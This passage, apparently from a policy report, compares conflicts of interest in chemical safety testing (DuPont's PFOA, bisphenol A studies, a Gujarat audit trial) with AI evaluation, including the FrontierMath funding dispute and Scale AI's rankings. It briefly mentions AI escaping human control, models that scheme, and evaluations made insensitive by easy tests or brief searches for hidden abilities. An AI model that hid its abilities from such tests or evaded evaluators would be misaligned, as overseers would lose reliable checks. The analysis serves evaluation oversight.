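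Nobody has comparable data for a pandemic that someone caused with an AI model's help, or for an AI system that permanently escapes human control. Evaluators have to estimate the risk of these events, which have never happened, from written plans and laboratory exercises. If they underestimate the danger, they may not get a chance to correct the limit later, the way EFSA corrected its limit for bisphenol A. The evidence on cyberattacks is already better, because investigators have real cases to study from the Hugging Face breach and the incidents at Anthropic. Regulators could start building an accident record by requiring companies to report such cases in a common format.

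## Conflicts of interest in chemical testing and AI evaluation

If companies compile an accident record themselves, it will lack any accident they choose not to report. The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell EPA promptly when they learn that a product may pose a substantial risk. DuPont, which used PFOA to make Teflon, learned in 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. It later found PFOA in drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. It did not tell EPA about either finding at the time. EPA took action in 2004, and DuPont settled the next year for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

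DuPont withheld findings that were inconvenient for it. In most cases, the evidence that a conflict of interest affected a result is less direct. The experts surveyed in 2024 agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds, but a motive to distort a result does not prove that anyone did so.

### Invented results and better records

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories ran a large share of American toxicology tests in the early 1970s, mostly for chemical and drug companies. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Investigators found that staff had invented results and replaced animals that died. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

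The FDA responded with the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which it finalized in 1978. Each study needs a written plan and a named director. The laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens, and a separate quality unit must inspect the work. The EPA and other countries adopted similar rules.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) makes it much harder to fabricate animal data, but the sponsor can still choose which strain of rat to use, so a laboratory can keep perfect records of a study that had little chance of finding harm.

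### Bisphenol A studies and their funders

The best-known evidence that study results are related to funding concerns bisphenol A, the plastics chemical whose tolerable intake EFSA cut sharply in 2023. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed low-dose animal experiments. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 found significant effects, but none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If funding made no difference, the chance that all 11 would be among the 21 studies that found no significant effects is less than one in a billion.

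*Bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2006) defended the review against a critic and contrasted it with an earlier one from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The American Plastics Council had paid for the Harvard review, which covered only 19 studies and called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak". Hughes had co-written the Harvard review, so working on an industry-funded review evidently did not fix his opinion permanently.

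The count rules out chance, but it doesn't show which group of studies was wrong. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* defends the studies that found no harm, pointing out that several followed official test guidelines and consistently found no harm at or below 5 mg per kilogram a day. One tested six doses, from 0.001 to 500 mg, across three generations of rats. Tyl (2009) makes a similar defence in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. She directed some of the criticised studies, and she distinguishes exploratory research from tests whose measures regulators have validated.

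This distinction has some merit, because part of the gap between the two groups could be false alarms on the government-funded side. A researcher who compares 20 unrelated features of treated and untreated animals has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the chemical does nothing. Academic researchers also have an interest in finding harm, because a new danger is easier to publish than a null result.

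But regulators then had to choose between the groups, and their criteria favoured the industry's studies. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers and colleagues (2009) object that the FDA relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practices when it judged bisphenol A safe. A panel of 38 experts and several reviews, covering about 700 articles, had judged the risks differently. According to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, the FDA dismissed seven of eight animal studies that had reported harm, for reasons that included unclear methods, fewer than three doses and fewer than ten replicates.

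Each of these reasons is defensible by itself, but together they favour laboratories with the money for large studies. A rule about quality can therefore sort studies by funder even if it doesn't mention funding. The rule did not exclude all academic work. Borrell reports in *Toxicology* that federal evaluators accepted experiments by Gail Prins, a reproductive physiologist, as suitable for informing decisions about the chemical.

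### Choosing a test that finds little

Vom Saal and Welshons (2006) criticise older studies that found no bisphenol A leaching from plastic for using instruments too crude to detect it. They report that living tissue responds to concentrations of about 0.23 parts per trillion. An instrument with a detection limit of one part per billion could miss concentrations more than 4,000 times that level.

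A study can also be insensitive because of the animals it uses. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Such a study would still pass a GLP inspection if the rats received the right dose and the laboratory kept the slides. Inexperienced staff could also make a study insensitive. One researcher quoted in *The Toxic Origins of Disease* complained that the industry had hired laboratories to repeat bisphenol A experiments with people who "had no idea how to do the work".

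Explaining what is wrong with choosing the insensitive rat is harder than it looks. If Douglas is right that every choice of method balances missed dangers against false alarms, a sponsor could claim that it worries more about false alarms than its critics do.

Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, argues that someone's preferences can make research defective, even though nobody can fully separate research from outside influences. On his account, scientists cannot check all of each other's work, so they rely on shared conventions about methods. These conventions also settle, roughly, how to balance false positives against false negatives. Researchers are biased if they break a convention to make the result they prefer more likely. Using a rat known to be insensitive to the kind of chemical being tested is biased in this sense, even if every number in the report is accurate.

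This explains why a cautious public agency and a self-serving sponsor are not equivalent, although both make value judgements. The explanation works less well where conventions are poor or missing, and AI evaluators have few conventions to break. For example, no norm sets how long testers should keep trying to draw out a model's ability. Agreed defaults like those in toxicology would therefore also help to detect bias.

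Toxicologists can also identify an insensitive test without asking about anyone's motives. They give some animals a known oestrogen as a positive control. If those animals show no effect, the test could not have detected a weaker oestrogen such as bisphenol A, so a negative result for bisphenol A means little. AI evaluators could do something similar by running a test on experts, or on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the test fails to detect the ability in them, it can't show that another model lacks it.

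### Companies that helped to write workplace limits

An interested party can also influence the limit itself. In the United States, many limits on chemicals in workplace air began as recommendations by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association. In 1971 the government turned hundreds of them into law.

Castleman and Ziem (1988) examined the association's records and found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 substances, and were the only basis for 15 of these. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies of the communications but mostly failed to get them. Employees of Dow and DuPont, listed as consultants, had taken the lead in drafting limits for their own employers' chemicals.

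Companies often had the only data, as AI developers do today, so excluding them would have left the association with little evidence. But their involvement seems to have affected the limits. Roach and Rappaport (1990) compared the limits with the studies cited to support them, and found that the limits matched the exposures already common in industry better than they matched the levels at which workers fell ill. The association seems to have been recording what companies could easily achieve, while the public took the limits for findings about safety.

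### Ties between AI developers and evaluators

AI evaluation has most of the same ties, but much less evidence about their effects.

| Tie | Example | Evidence that it changes results |
|---|---|---|
| Developers judge their own models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology tests | A motive only; published reports omit details that could reveal bias |
| Developers choose and pay evaluators | Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture | A motive only in AI; measured bias in other industries |
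| Developers control access and publication | OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigators | The limits are documented, but not their effect on the findings |
| Evaluators sell other services | Scale AI, which sells training data and ranks models | Bias in a simulation, none visible in the real rankings |
| Evaluators share funders or staff with companies or campaigners | Dan Hendrycks's roles in a Californian bill and an evaluation company | A motive only |
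| Evaluators hold strong views about AI | Evaluators who worry about catastrophe, or who dismiss it | A motive only, which could push results either way |

Kalkar and colleagues compare the second tie with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and mandatory evaluation would create work for such organisations, but evidence supports the comparison. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of rating agencies. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared an agency paid by the issuers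 of securities with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worry about evaluators that also sell something to the companies they rate. Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere among its customers while also ranking their models on a private leaderboard. To see whether this could matter, Bansal and Maini simulated two such firms:

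1. They used two language models with similar public ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for the firms' expert staff.
2. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions.
3. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's.
4. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to 805 questions.

GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51 per cent of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39 per cent of the time. Which copy came out ahead therefore depended on the judge, although neither judge had money at stake or had seen the questions in advance. People who write training data and then grade the results may simply recognise their own style.

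The experiment doesn't show how large the bias is in practice. Language models are imperfect substitutes for human experts, and without a neutral judge nobody can tell how much of Claude's preference reflected a real difference in quality. Bansal and Maini also say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, released a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, whereas earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

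Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The gap between this result and OpenAI's isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different version of the model, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

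The conflict of interest was therefore real and was disclosed late, but nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. The secrecy still did harm, because readers of the first announcement could not take the funding into account, and those who learned of it later could not check a verbal promise.

### Pressure towards alarming results

An AI developer gains from a high score in mathematics. A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities also advertises a powerful model, but it may bring restrictions. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used moderately frightening results to their own advantage. Evaluators have a similar temptation, because a headline about a scheming model attracts more attention than a careful estimate of how often the model schemes.

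Leicht also describes ties outside the companies. Many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect seeking work for their sister organisations. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht says the conflict was eventually remedied but reduced political support for the bill. He wants evaluators to act more like ordinary contractors and leave the campaigning to organisations with no stake in the evaluation business.

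Some opponents of strict rules also have company ties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examined an article in which seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong AI policies. Five of them had company affiliations that the article didn't list, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The article later gained a note saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it still didn't name the companies.

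None of this shows that an evaluator has exaggerated a result or that the seventeen researchers argued in bad faith. Their affiliations don't make their argument any better or worse. Affiliations matter more when readers have to trust a judgement they cannot check, such as whether testers tried hard enough.

Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family own shares. They admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Evaluators can't get rid of their opinions the way they can sell shares. People with opposing views could partly address this by agreeing on a test and its cutoff before anyone sees the score.

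### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence about remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

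But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, of which 240 kept the old system for two years. For the other 233, they made four changes:

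- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, which showed how far the auditors' figures there were from the truth. The clearest signs that auditors had made up figures were readings for particles in chimney smoke that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

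| System | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as meeting the particle limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that met the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the repeat readings. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Plants then polluted less, and the largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

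Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference was not due to more honest firms joining the new system. Better terms were enough to change much of what these firms reported. This counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues mention, that auditors with close ties to a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

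Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't be used to measure how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### How far the trial carries over to AI

AI developers choose, and often pay, the outsiders who assess them. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. The auditors there were licensed, so the trial is a reason not to rely on licences and reputation alone. It also gives some support to the designs described earlier in which an administrator assigns evaluators and pays them from a common fund.

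The same changes are unlikely to improve AI evaluation as much as they improved auditing in Gujarat. Many auditors there apparently invented readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything comparable. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can do so more subtly, for example by choosing an easy test or searching only briefly for hidden abilities, and repeat tests are worse at catching this.

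A second team that measures a chimney's emissions with the same instrument can expect roughly the same number, but two honest AI teams may get very different results because one found better prompts. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to use the standard methods and skip unusual ones that might reveal more. Rewarding an evaluator for finding an ability the other team missed would be better, although Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid any payment that rises with the number of failures found, since that would encourage false alarms.

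Checking a sample of reports is also less effective when there are few of them. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had an 89 per cent chance that the colleges would check at least one. At the same rate of checking, an AI evaluator that publishes four reports a year would have a 59 per cent chance of having any of them checked. With so few reports, an oversight body would have to repeat most of the evaluations. Assigning evaluators at random is also harder when only a few organisations can do the work and several already have agreements with the same developers.

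Finally, Gujarat had a legal limit and a regulator that punished plants for breaking it. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. In AI, the developer chooses the cutoff and how to respond to the score, so an evaluator could report the score honestly and still have no effect.

### Which remedy fits which problem

Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial incentives. Such disclosure takes little effort and would have prevented the worst of the FrontierMath dispute. But a reader who learns that a developer paid for a test still doesn't know whether to adjust the score, or by how much.

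Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, which protects results from being suppressed, but only results an evaluator already has. DuPont kept quiet about blood and water results from its own staff, and an AI developer could do the same with an internal test. If developers had to register tests before running them, outsiders could see that a result was missing.

One remedy for the problem at Scale AI is to separate evaluation from other services. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI evaluators. In a small field, such a rule could exclude some good evaluators, because the firms that know most about training data may also be among the best at judging models.

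When evaluators are paid from a common fund, their income depends less on satisfying any one client. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products since 1992, though they still run the clinical trials themselves. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the EPA and the motor industry and has separate committees to oversee and review its research. Voluntary funds are a weaker safeguard. Meta gave an initial $130 million to the trust behind its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board depends on Meta for further funding. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require AI companies to contribute.

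The most expensive remedy is for the state to repeat the tests. The US government tried this with bisphenol A by inviting academic researchers to work with its own laboratories in the CLARITY-BPA programme. *Consortium-Based Science* (Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues, 2012) describes this approach as collaborative. It removed the chemical industry from the choice of test, but the dispute continued. *Exposed*, an investigation by the environmental news outlet EHN, reports that the FDA insisted on a type of rat that earlier work had found to be insensitive to oestrogen. It also reports signs that bisphenol A had contaminated animals in a preliminary study, which would make treated and untreated groups look more alike if it happened again in the main study.

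The FDA had already declared bisphenol A safe, so it had a position to defend even though it had no product to sell. A government AI institute could have a similar conflict of interest if it had already cleared a model, or if its ministers wanted the country's AI companies to succeed. A repeat test is more useful if people who doubt the first result help design it and it includes a positive control that both sides accept in advance.
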